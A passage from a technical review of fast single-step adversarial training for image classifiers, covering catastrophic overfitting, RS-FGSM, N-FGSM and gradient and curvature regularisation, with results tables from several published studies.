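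PGD also relies on gradients, so these scores cannot fully rule out masking. For a small enough network, mixed-integer linear programming can determine whether any perturbation in the ball changes the prediction, without following the loss gradient. Wong and colleagues applied it to two small MNIST networks trained at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1, the RS-FGSM network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained network on 96.7%. Their accuracies under the PGD attack were 97.5% and 97.7%, so the attack missed vulnerabilities in 0.7% and 1.0% of test images. At ε = 0.3, the exact computation would have taken too long, so the only evidence is their accuracy under the PGD attack, which was 88.8% and 89.9%.

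### The discovery of catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues plotted robustness during training and found that FGSM training from a zero start works for a while, though it had seemed never to work. The network becomes reasonably robust to PGD, then loses all of that robustness within a couple of epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later recorded a typical case in which, around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD until then.

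Wong and colleagues called this overfitting because the network fits the FGSM examples. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on the training images and worse on new ones. After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD is 0% on the training images too.

This makes the collapse easy to notice. After each epoch, one can run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and stop training if the accuracy has suddenly dropped. Stopping early gave the zero-start network 38.86% robust accuracy instead of none, and the network with a step size of 16/255 reached 40.38%. Both reached only about 71% clean accuracy because training ended before they had converged.

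The discovery could explain earlier failures. An FGSM-trained network could be robust to PGD for most of the run and then collapse, so anyone who tested it only at the end of training would have found no robustness. Learning-rate schedules and the number of epochs also affect whether a run collapses, so two groups could use the same attack and reach opposite conclusions.

### Where the random start fails

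Pan and Yao count RS-FGSM among the first methods to mitigate catastrophic overfitting, but the collapse returns when the perturbation budget grows. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five seeds each. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255. At 10/255, RS-FGSM had 0% robust accuracy.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, repeated the comparison with three seeds and got the same pattern:

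| Budget | Plain FGSM | RS-FGSM | PGD training, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.4% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 51.3% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |

The random start lowers robust accuracy by about a percentage point at the budgets where plain FGSM works, and slightly raises clean accuracy (87.0% against 85.6% at 6/255). A somewhat weaker training attack would have both effects.

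Early stopping recovers only part of the lost robustness. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained 22.24% robust accuracy from RS-FGSM by stopping before the collapse, compared with 30.65% from ten-step PGD training.

RS-FGSM can collapse even at 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.00% for RS-FGSM and 52.08% for PGD training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found 0.36% for RS-FGSM on SVHN. They also trained a wider, 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where RS-FGSM reached 0.00% and PGD training 54.58%. Success at 8/255 therefore depends on the dataset and the network as well as the attack.

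The results on ImageNet conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 with either method. At 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% for RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on smaller images first, as Wong and colleagues had done, but de Jorge and colleagues skipped that step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other seeds because training on ImageNet takes so much computation. Both methods may be close to their limit at 6/255, in which case small differences in training could decide which one collapses.

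Longer training also brings the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained with 25 seeds on a standard 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. The collapse limits how robust RS-FGSM can make a network, because the runs that lasted past epoch 50, when the learning rate drops, were more robust just before collapsing than networks trained on the short schedule.

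Chen and colleagues ran RS-FGSM ten times at 8/255 with a standard learning-rate schedule and a step of 10/255. The best run reached 46.30%, but the average was 42.11%, which they attributed to many failed runs. None of the failed runs can have scored 0%, since a single zero would have kept the average at or below 41.67%. Each either collapsed only partially or was scored on a network saved before the collapse.

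A better starting point does not prevent the collapse either. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) replaced the noise with the result of a seven-step PGD attack and then added the single step. At large budgets, the network sometimes regained lost robustness, but it still collapsed with enough training.

### The case for diverse examples

Wong and colleagues suggested that training examples have to cover the whole ε-ball. FGSM and R+FGSM examples never include a pixel value moved partway to the edge, so a network trained on them could learn to be robust only at the values they do include.

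Two of their observations fit this. With a step of 16/255, which is 2ε, every pixel value reaches the edge of the ball wherever it started, so the training examples are all corners again, as in plain FGSM, and the network collapses. PGD attacks on a collapsed network also tend to find perturbations partway between the image and the edge, whereas on a network that hasn't collapsed they tend to end near the edge.

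Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by removing the diversity from ten-step PGD training. They moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so that every pixel value changed by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Their PGD training did not use random starts either. A network can therefore become robust to the whole ball by training only on corners, if the attack finds good ones.

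This shows that examples from inside the ball are not necessary. They may still be useful in single-step training, where the attack is worse at choosing corners and making it fail can reduce the training loss more.

### The case for shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. FGSM always uses the full length of ε√d, whereas noise followed by clipping leaves many pixel values short of the edge. Their Lemma 1 bounds the average length for any step size α from 0 to 2ε:

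E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

The expression under the second root is the mean squared change of one pixel value. Suppose that the gradient entry for that value is positive. After the gradient step, the change is uniformly distributed between α − ε and α + ε, and clipping then lowers everything above ε to ε. Averaging the square of the result gives

(1/2ε) · [ ∫ u² du from α − ε to ε, plus αε² ] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

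A negative gradient entry gives the same value by symmetry, and summing over d pixel values multiplies it by d. The result is an upper bound because an average length cannot exceed the root of the average squared length, but the two are almost equal for images with thousands of pixel values. The calculation also assumes that the sign of each gradient entry is independent of the noise on that pixel value, which should be nearly true when thousands of other pixel values also influence the gradient.

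For the recommended step, α = 1.25ε, the three terms are 0.333ε², 0.781ε² and −0.326ε², which add up to 0.789ε². The square root is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. The same formula gives 0.82ε for α = ε and exactly ε for α = 2ε. Training collapsed with a step of 16/255, which is 2ε at this budget. The random start does not shorten the perturbation at that step, so diversity and length can each explain the collapse.

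If length is what matters, then plain FGSM with a smaller step should do as well as RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared them at 8/255 over five seeds, using early stopping for all three methods:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% ± 1.74 |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% ± 0.48 |
| RS-FGSM, step 10/255 | 45.60% ± 0.19 |

FGSM with the smaller step uses no randomness and still matches RS-FGSM. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) likewise found that FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse, and that larger steps make a collapse more likely.

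The comparison shows that a network can reach this level of robustness at 8/255 without noise. It is weaker evidence that a smaller step prevents the collapse as well as noise does, because early stopping selects a network from before any collapse. Training with a step of 7/255 is the same as plain FGSM training at a budget of 7/255, and in their own sweep plain FGSM only worked up to 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that smaller steps can give robustness well beyond the training budget without early stopping. But a smaller step never reaches the outer part of the ball, so it cannot match PGD training at large budgets.

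### What length leaves unexplained

The sweep over budgets provides a more direct test. RS-FGSM still works at 9/255, where its average perturbation changes each pixel value by about 0.89 × 9/255, or 8/255. Plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by the same amount but ends with 0.02% robust accuracy. The noise must therefore have some effect besides shortening the perturbation.

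The perturbation's direction may also matter, since the loss is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and an RS-FGSM perturbation is partly random. Another possibility is that it matters where the gradient is computed. RS-FGSM computes it away from the image, and doing so exposed the masking on ImageNet in 2017.

The MNIST results of Wong and colleagues, who tried both kinds of noise with both step sizes, are also hard to explain by perturbation length. The lengths in the table are calculated as in Lemma 1 and ignore the limits on pixel values at black and white, which shorten many perturbations on MNIST.

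| Noise | Gradient step | Root-mean-square change per pixel value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε/2 | 0.66ε | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Either −ε/2 or ε/2 | ε/2 | 0.71ε | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Either −ε/2 or ε/2 | ε | 0.79ε | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | ε | 0.82ε | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The longest perturbations gave the most robust and most consistent networks. The kind of noise mattered more than the length, and uniform noise did best with both step sizes. This seems to favor the diversity explanation, although uniform noise varies both the training examples and the points at which the attack computes its gradient.

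Later experiments are also evidence against the idea that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues trained with noise larger than ε and no clipping, which makes perturbations longer than FGSM's, and avoided the collapse. Niu and colleagues added noise that did not shorten the perturbation and also concluded that length was not the explanation.

### Recovery and smoothing

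Li and colleagues tested robustness every ten batches, whereas most researchers test it once per epoch. In a 30-epoch RS-FGSM run that seemed to go well, robust accuracy dropped suddenly near the end, then recovered within a few batches. They concluded that RS-FGSM recovers from catastrophic overfitting rather than avoiding it. When the gradient at the image becomes misleading, some of the random starts still lead to damaging perturbations, and training on those restores the network's robustness.

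To test this, they removed the random start, monitored robustness on held-out images, and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever robustness dropped sharply. The network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time and finished the long schedule still robust, whereas ordinary RS-FGSM collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. Quick recovery is therefore enough to keep single-step training going, but because PGD did the repairs, the experiment doesn't establish that the noise works only through recovery. When they added the random start back, collapses became much rarer, so the noise also seems to prevent some of them.

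Chen and colleagues explain the noise as a form of smoothing. They measured how much the training attack raises the loss. Without a random start, the attack lowered the loss, which means that the step had overshot. With a random start, it usually raised the loss about as much as PGD did. A smoother function allows larger steps, and averaging a function over random shifts of its input makes it smoother. RS-FGSM can be read as one step on such an averaged loss, using a single random draw in place of the average. Chen and colleagues regard the shorter-perturbation account as a special case, because a loss that is nearly linear is also smooth.

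The one-pixel example used earlier for R+FGSM shows both the appeal and the weakness of this view. The slope at δ = 0 points FGSM in the wrong direction, but the average slope from −1 to 1 is the total rise divided by the width, (2.36 − 0.04)/2 = 1.16, so an attack on the averaged loss would step in the right direction. RS-FGSM instead uses the slope at one random point, which has the wrong sign on about 37% of the interval. Most starts still give the right direction in this example, but nothing in the training objective keeps the wrong-sign share from growing as the weights change.

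## Does stronger noise without clipping work better?

Stronger noise without clipping works better on the datasets that most of this research uses. De Jorge and colleagues doubled the range of the noise in RS-FGSM and stopped clipping the perturbation to the ε-ball. The resulting method, N-FGSM, takes no more computation than RS-FGSM, and it trained networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255 without a collapse. On one set of medical images, however, a network trained with N-FGSM had almost no robustness.

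### Noise as part of the data

RS-FGSM counts the noise as part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step have to share one budget. De Jorge and colleagues treated the noise as data augmentation instead, meaning a change to the training images, like cropping or mirroring them. Augmentation happens before the attack and does not use up any of its budget. For each image, N-FGSM does the following:

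1. Draw every entry of the noise η uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.
2. Add the noise to the image: x_aug = x + η.
3. Compute the gradient at the noisy image and take a full step from there: x′ = x_aug + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x_aug, y; θ)).
4. Update the weights on x′, without clipping it back to the ε-ball around x.

During training, pixel values can move by up to 3ε, and about half end up more than ε from where they started. At test time, attacks must still stay within ε of the clean image.

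### What clipping does to strong noise

Suppose the noise raises a pixel value by 1.5ε and the gradient there is positive, so a gradient step of ε brings the total change to 2.5ε. Clipping would reduce that change to ε. Clipping the noise alone would give the same result, so the gradient step has no effect when clipping is used.

De Jorge and colleagues measured this over whole images. They clipped the noise on its own, clipped the noise plus the gradient step, and divided the Euclidean distance between the two results by the length of the image vector. They call this the effective step size. It always equals the full step without clipping, but it shrank when they clipped, and the training perturbations became more like pure noise.

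We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming, as in Lemma 1, that the noise on a pixel value is independent of the sign of its gradient. For a step of ε and noise between −k and k, the root-mean-square effect of the gradient step after clipping is 0.82ε at k = ε, 0.65ε at k = 2ε and 0.46ε at k = 4ε. At k = 4ε, the gradient step makes no difference to five pixel values in eight.

At a budget of 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop grew with the noise. This would be expected if clipped perturbations are mostly noise, because de Jorge and colleagues found that training on noise alone gave models some robustness at very small budgets but little at larger ones.

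### Results across budgets

The table gives robust accuracy for an 18-layer residual network under PGD-50-10 (50 steps from each of 10 random starts), averaged over three seeds. CIFAR-100 has images similar to those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. GradAlign, a regulariser by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that rewards gradient alignment, was the best single-step method at large budgets before N-FGSM.

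| Dataset and budget | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign | PGD training, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 66.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.0% | 27.7% | 26.6% | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 0.0% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 16.6% |
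| SVHN, 4/255 | 71.3% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 74.8% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.0% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 54.0% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.0% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 37.7% |

N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign in every row and uses about a third of the compute because GradAlign has to differentiate a gradient. Niu and colleagues measured a larger gap, with GradAlign taking about four times as long as FGSM training.

Gradient masking does not seem to explain these scores. De Jorge and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. N-FGSM scored 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, slightly above GradAlign's 44.1% and 18.4%.

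N-FGSM loses some clean accuracy relative to RS-FGSM, with 80.6% compared with 84.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD training had about the same clean accuracy as N-FGSM, at 80.7%, and was somewhat more robust.

### Longer perturbations without a collapse

These results are awkward for the idea that a random start works by shortening the perturbation. Suppose again that the gradient for a pixel value is positive and independent of the noise. The noise is uniform between −2ε and 2ε and the step adds ε, so the total change is uniform between −ε and 3ε. Its mean square is

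(1/4ε) · ∫ u² du from −ε to 3ε = 7ε²/3

and the square root is about 1.53ε. (The average absolute change is 1.25ε.) FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, and RS-FGSM by about 0.89ε. The longest of these perturbations is therefore the one that avoids the collapse at large budgets.

Changing the noise and the step separately shows this more clearly. The accuracies below are from de Jorge and colleagues, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without clipping. The lengths come from their formula, √(k²/3 + α²), where the noise is between −k and k and the step is α.

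| Noise range | Gradient step | Root-mean-square change per pixel value | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε | 1.00ε | 0.0% |
| ±0.5ε | ε | 1.04ε | 47.9% |
| ±0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.28ε | 0.0% |
| ±ε | 1.25ε | 1.38ε | 49.7% |
| ±2ε | 0.75ε | 1.38ε | 44.4% |
| ±2ε | ε | 1.53ε | 48.1% |
| ±2ε | 1.25ε | 1.70ε | 49.8% |

Adding noise to plain FGSM makes the perturbation longer and prevents the collapse. Increasing the noise from ±0.5ε to ±ε at a step of 1.25ε does the same. Among the runs that did not collapse, robust accuracy depended almost entirely on the size of the gradient step. Two settings with the same overall perturbation length differ by five percentage points in robust accuracy because their step sizes differ.

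N-FGSM takes a full step of ε from the point where it computes the gradient, exactly as plain FGSM does, yet only plain FGSM collapses at that step length. The distance over which the linear approximation has to hold therefore can't explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse. Step length still matters, however. With noise of ±ε, a step of 1.5ε brought the collapse back, so a longer step seems to need more noise.

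N-FGSM does not work simply because it trains on a larger ball than the one used in testing. When de Jorge and colleagues trained RS-FGSM at 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, it scored 0%. GradAlign's score rose from 48.1% to 50.6% with the larger training budget, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. Extra noise reduces clean accuracy much less than a longer gradient step does, because a random change to an image affects the loss far less than a change along the gradient.

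### Noise as an implicit regulariser

Tramèr and colleagues used a random step to escape sharp bends in the loss near the image. De Jorge and colleagues think that, with enough noise and no clipping, the same step can keep those bends from forming and so make the loss smoother without an explicit penalty.

A second-order expansion shows how that could happen. Averaged over noise between −k and k, the loss is approximately

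E[ℓ(x + η)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (k²/6) · (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + H_dd)

In a second-order expansion of the loss, the gradient term averages to zero because the noise does, so the noise affects the average loss only through the sum of the curvatures along the pixel axes. For a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, these curvatures are never negative away from the kinks, and they grow with the square of the logits' sensitivity to each pixel. Training on noisy images therefore penalises that sensitivity, and doubling the noise quadruples the penalty. This is only a rough guide to N-FGSM, which adds a gradient step to the noise and may use noise too large for the expansion to be accurate.

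The direct evidence comes from plots of the loss around a test image, which de Jorge and colleagues computed over a plane with one axis along the FGSM perturbation and the other along a random direction. After FGSM or RS-FGSM training had collapsed, the loss surface was badly distorted. After N-FGSM training, the loss rose almost linearly, much as it did with GradAlign. The input gradients also stayed small with N-FGSM, while in the collapsed networks they grew by several orders of magnitude.

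These plots don't show whether the distorted loss or the collapse came first. A collapsed network has a distorted loss almost by definition, so anything that prevented the collapse would produce the same contrast. A better test is whether noise makes the loss more linear in ordinary training, which has no attack and so cannot collapse. Niu and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10. Gradient alignment fell during training, but adding noise to the images kept it clearly higher throughout.

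### From gradient alignment to plain noise

Niu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method by removing parts of GradAlign until it stopped working. GradAlign compares gradients at the clean image and a noisy copy. Their first simplification, LogitAlign, instead computes an FGSM example from each image and penalises differences between the network's outputs on the two examples. LogitAlign took about half as long as GradAlign and did slightly better.

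They then dropped the comparison and trained on a weighted sum of two ordinary losses:

(1 − λ) · ℓ(x + δ₁, y) + λ · ℓ(x + η + δ₂, y)

Here δ₁ is the FGSM perturbation of the clean image and δ₂ is that of the noisy one. Increasing λ reduced the collapse. Setting λ = 1 discards the clean image and leaves only noise followed by FGSM. This method, called NoiseAug, worked about as well as LogitAlign.

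NoiseAug clips the gradient step to ε but not the noise. Since the step starts from zero, clipping it just gives a full step of ε, so the only real difference from N-FGSM is the default noise range, ±3ε instead of ±2ε. The two methods also have similar results. On CIFAR-10, NoiseAug reached 48.2% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 29.4% at 16/255, averaged over five seeds. Adding a random start inside the ε-ball lowered these to 46.4% and 25.8%. The random start shared the ε budget with the gradient step, which weakened the training attack even though the image already had plenty of noise.

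Three other strong augmentations failed as substitutes for noise in FGSM training. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. At 16/255, FGSM training with each of them ended at 0.0% robust accuracy, and none of them raised gradient alignment. In PGD training, all three reduced robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness on test images in long runs, while noise barely helped. So noise does not seem to work simply by making the training data more varied.

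Niu and colleagues trained a tiny network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters, at a budget of 10/255. With plain FGSM training, one filter turned into a Laplace filter, which subtracts a pixel's neighbours from the pixel and so responds strongly to fine-grained noise. Neither GradAlign nor NoiseAug produced such a filter. This fits the regularisation account well, since a filter that amplifies noise hurts performance when every training image is noisy. It is less certain that the same thing causes the collapse in a deep network.

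### Noise that never changes

If the noise works by smoothing the network, it might not have to be redrawn each time an image is used in training. Li, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022), training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 110 epochs. They first tried setting a random share of the pixels to zero before computing the FGSM perturbation. Masking 10% or 20% of the pixels only delayed the collapse until near the end of training. With 30% masked, the network reached 48.5% accuracy under PGD-50-10.

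They then gave each image one mask for the whole run. Fixed masks had to be larger. Training still collapsed with 30% masks, but 40% masks gave 47.2%. Fixed noise also worked. RS-FGSM scored 45.2% with a single noise pattern per image and 45.4% with fresh noise.

It is surprising that fixed noise works if noise helps because the network cannot mislead the attack at every possible starting point. With a fixed pattern, each image has only one starting point, which the network sees again in every epoch. However, all images share the same filters and the patterns differ from image to image, so a filter that amplifies noise would still fit the training set poorly. The result therefore shows that the noise does not have to be redrawn, but not that training can do without it.

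The fixed-noise run is weaker evidence about perturbation length. Li, Liu and colleagues kept RS-FGSM's clipping in that run, so the perturbations were still shorter than FGSM's. Their small error margins also come from attacking the final network three times, not from training three networks. The margins therefore don't measure variation between training runs, and collapses often vary from seed to seed.

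Two of their other remedies also point to the first layer. Without noise, penalising the size of its weights gave 46.9% robust accuracy, and moving its filters two pixels at a time instead of one gave 47.2%. At 16/255, the weight penalty still gave 25.1%, but accuracy with the two-pixel step fell to 0%.

Masks are less dependable than strong noise when the task gets harder. At a perturbation size of 16/255, robust accuracy was 20.4% with random masks and 19.1% with fixed ones. On a wider, 34-layer network at 8/255, Li, Liu and colleagues had to mask 70% of the pixels to keep training stable. Robust accuracy on that network was 34.4% with random masks and 23.5% with fixed ones, compared with 51.2% for GradAlign.

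### More smoothing within the budget

Chen and colleagues, who read the random start as smoothing, put the idea into a formula. The attack should look for

maximum over δ of E[ ℓ(x + δ + uξ, y; θ) ]

where ξ is uniform between −1 and 1 in every entry, and u sets how widely the loss is averaged. RS-FGSM corresponds to u = ε. A larger u would give a smoother objective, but δ + uξ has to stay inside the ε-ball, and they regarded that limit as binding. N-FGSM gets past it by dropping the limit. Chen and colleagues kept it and looked for a better starting point inside the ball.

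Random noise in the input hardly changes the logits, so Backward Smoothing adds random noise to the logits and works backwards to the input. One gradient step finds a perturbation ξ* inside the ball that brings the network's output closer to the noisy logits. A second gradient step, starting from x + ξ*, then increases the difference between the outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. The training loss is that of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty on this difference to the loss on the clean image.

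Chen and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the greatest upward curvature in any direction, to check that the starting points were smoother. This eigenvalue was generally lower at randomly perturbed images than at the originals, and much lower at Backward Smoothing's starting points. This is some evidence that where the attack computes its gradient matters in itself.

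The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.30% | 82 |
| TRADES loss, random start, one step | 46.98% | 126 |
| TRADES loss, random start, two steps | 48.78% | 164 |
| Backward Smoothing | 52.50% | 164 |
| TRADES, ten steps | 52.74% | 482 |

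The fair comparison is with the two-step version, because both methods compute two gradients for the attack. Backward Smoothing's better starting point adds 3.7 points. AutoAttack gave a similar ordering on a wider network, with 51.1% for Backward Smoothing and 53.1% for full TRADES. But Backward Smoothing takes twice as long as RS-FGSM, so it is more comparable to low-compute multi-step training than to N-FGSM.

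### Where N-FGSM loses robustness

De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM at larger budgets than usual and found no collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, though at 24/255 the network was only 40.2% accurate on clean images and 15.3% under attack. FGSM training also collapses when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes or their Euclidean length, and N-FGSM avoided the collapse in those cases too.

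N-FGSM did not collapse on a longer schedule, but it showed robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%. GradAlign declined by about as much, so this looks like the ordinary overfitting of long adversarial training. Saving the best network during training avoids most of the drop, but the long schedule then gains almost nothing over the short one, which reaches 48.1%.

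The shortfall against PGD training is harder to avoid. On CIFAR-10 it grows from 3.2 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 16/255, and on SVHN from 8.3 points at 8/255 to 11.5 at 12/255. Strong noise keeps the single gradient step useful, but one step still covers the perturbation ball less thoroughly than PGD's ten.

The default settings also fail in some cases. The 18-layer network needed noise of ±3ε on SVHN at 12/255. A wider, 28-layer network needed ±4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, but on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, shortening the gradient step worked better than adding noise. For ImageNet, de Jorge and colleagues used weaker noise, a step of 4/255 at a budget of 6/255, and a learning-rate schedule they had found by accident while debugging. N-FGSM reached 17.1% on ImageNet, slightly above the 16.5% of RS-FGSM.

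With too little noise, the outcome can depend on the random seed. Using noise of ±ε at 16/255, Niu and colleagues averaged 16.4% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a control run on CIFAR-10 with noise of ±ε, an FGSM step and no clipping to the ε-ball. Two of three seeds reached 49.3% under AutoAttack but the third collapsed, so dropping the clipping is evidently not enough by itself to prevent collapse.

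N-FGSM fails most clearly on unfamiliar data. Teymourian and colleagues trained it at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, using the best settings from earlier work. Clean accuracy was 74.9%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.9%. Their own method, SORA, which shortens the gradient step when the loss starts to bend, reached 35.5% with the same network. The gap was smaller on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, where N-FGSM reached 15.5% and SORA 18.6%.

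Teymourian and colleagues did search for better settings for the methods that failed, although they had a reason to tune their own method more carefully. They found no settings that worked well on PathMNIST without performing much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. SORA's behaviour suggests a possible reason. It used the longest step allowed for almost the whole run on CIFAR-10, but repeatedly had to shorten the step on PathMNIST. A fixed step of ε probably overshoots on images like those in PathMNIST, and the noise that compensates for this on CIFAR-10 is not enough there.

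## Can the loss be made linear by penalising its worst departure from a straight line?

The loss can be made more linear this way, but a single gradient step is not enough to find the worst departure. Local linearity regularisation (LLR), which Qin and colleagues built on their measure γ, searches the ε-ball for the point where the linear approximation is least accurate and adds the error there to the training loss. With two steps, LLR produced a robust network where ordinary adversarial training collapsed, but with one step it produced almost no robustness. Two simpler, earlier methods penalised the size of the gradient at the image and the curvature along a single direction, respectively.

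### Penalising the size of the gradient

The simplest way to smooth the loss is to add the squared length of the input gradient to it:

ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ‖g‖₂²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient with respect to the weights, which is why the technique, first published in 1991, is called double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed it as a defence in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and found that it made networks more robust to adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

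The penalty applies only at the training images, so a function can be flat at each of those points and steep right beside them. In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) tested whether training finds such functions. They fitted a small ReLU network to 100 noisy samples of sin(5x) and penalised its slope at those samples. The fitted curve became smoother everywhere, and the best penalty strength cut the error on noise-free test points tenfold. To check that the network could represent a function that is flat only near the samples, they added a second point 0.001 to the right of each sample, with the same value, so that fitting the data required a small flat step at each pair. The network fitted the data. They concluded that gradient descent does not find such functions even though the network can represent them.

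That reply applies to training without an attack, where a bend in the loss near the image does little to lower the training loss. In FGSM training, such a bend lowers the adversarial loss, and the collapses described earlier show that gradient descent does produce it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added the gradient penalty to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At 8/255 it prevented the collapse and gave 46.69% robust accuracy. At 16/255 the average over five seeds was 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, so the penalty probably failed in some runs and worked in others.

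A network can also satisfy the penalty without any bend, by becoming overconfident. Varga and colleagues show that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the logits multiplied by the error in the predicted probabilities. In a two-class problem with equally steep logits, a network that gives the correct class 99.9% probability therefore has a loss gradient a hundred times smaller than one that gives it 90%, which makes its loss look flatter. For this reason, Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, describe the field as sceptical of defences based on small gradients, several of which had turned out to rely on gradient masking.

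Later work got better results from the penalty. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) replaced the squared length with ε‖g‖₁, the rise in loss under FGSM's linear model. They fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network, on clean ImageNet images only. It reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training with three PGD steps reached 56.12%, but training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch. Masking is an unlikely explanation for the penalty's score, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

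The result depended on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. With ReLU, a 50-layer residual network reached only 16.94% clean and 6.82% robust accuracy. With GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, the same method reached 60.34% and 30.00%, close to the 32.64% robust accuracy of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the kinks in ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps and the penalty therefore has no reliable gradient for training to use. Varga and colleagues had noticed the same discontinuity in 2017 but saw no harm from it, perhaps because their task needed much weaker penalties.

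### Penalising curvature in one direction

A penalty on curvature addresses the objection more directly, because it depends on how the gradient changes away from the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) arrived at one in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by studying how adversarial training changes the loss. They fine-tuned an ordinary 18-layer CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The curvature of the loss fell sharply, and one gradient step now reduced accuracy almost as much as twenty.

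To see whether low curvature could itself cause robustness, they analysed a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the network errs, and let ν be the greatest upward curvature in any direction. The smallest perturbation that fools the network then has a Euclidean length of at least

(‖g‖₂/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1 )

If ‖g‖₂ and c are both 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.33 when ν is 12. Upward curvature thus brings adversarial examples closer to the image. Downward curvature instead makes a single step overshoot, which hides the examples. A useful penalty should discourage both.

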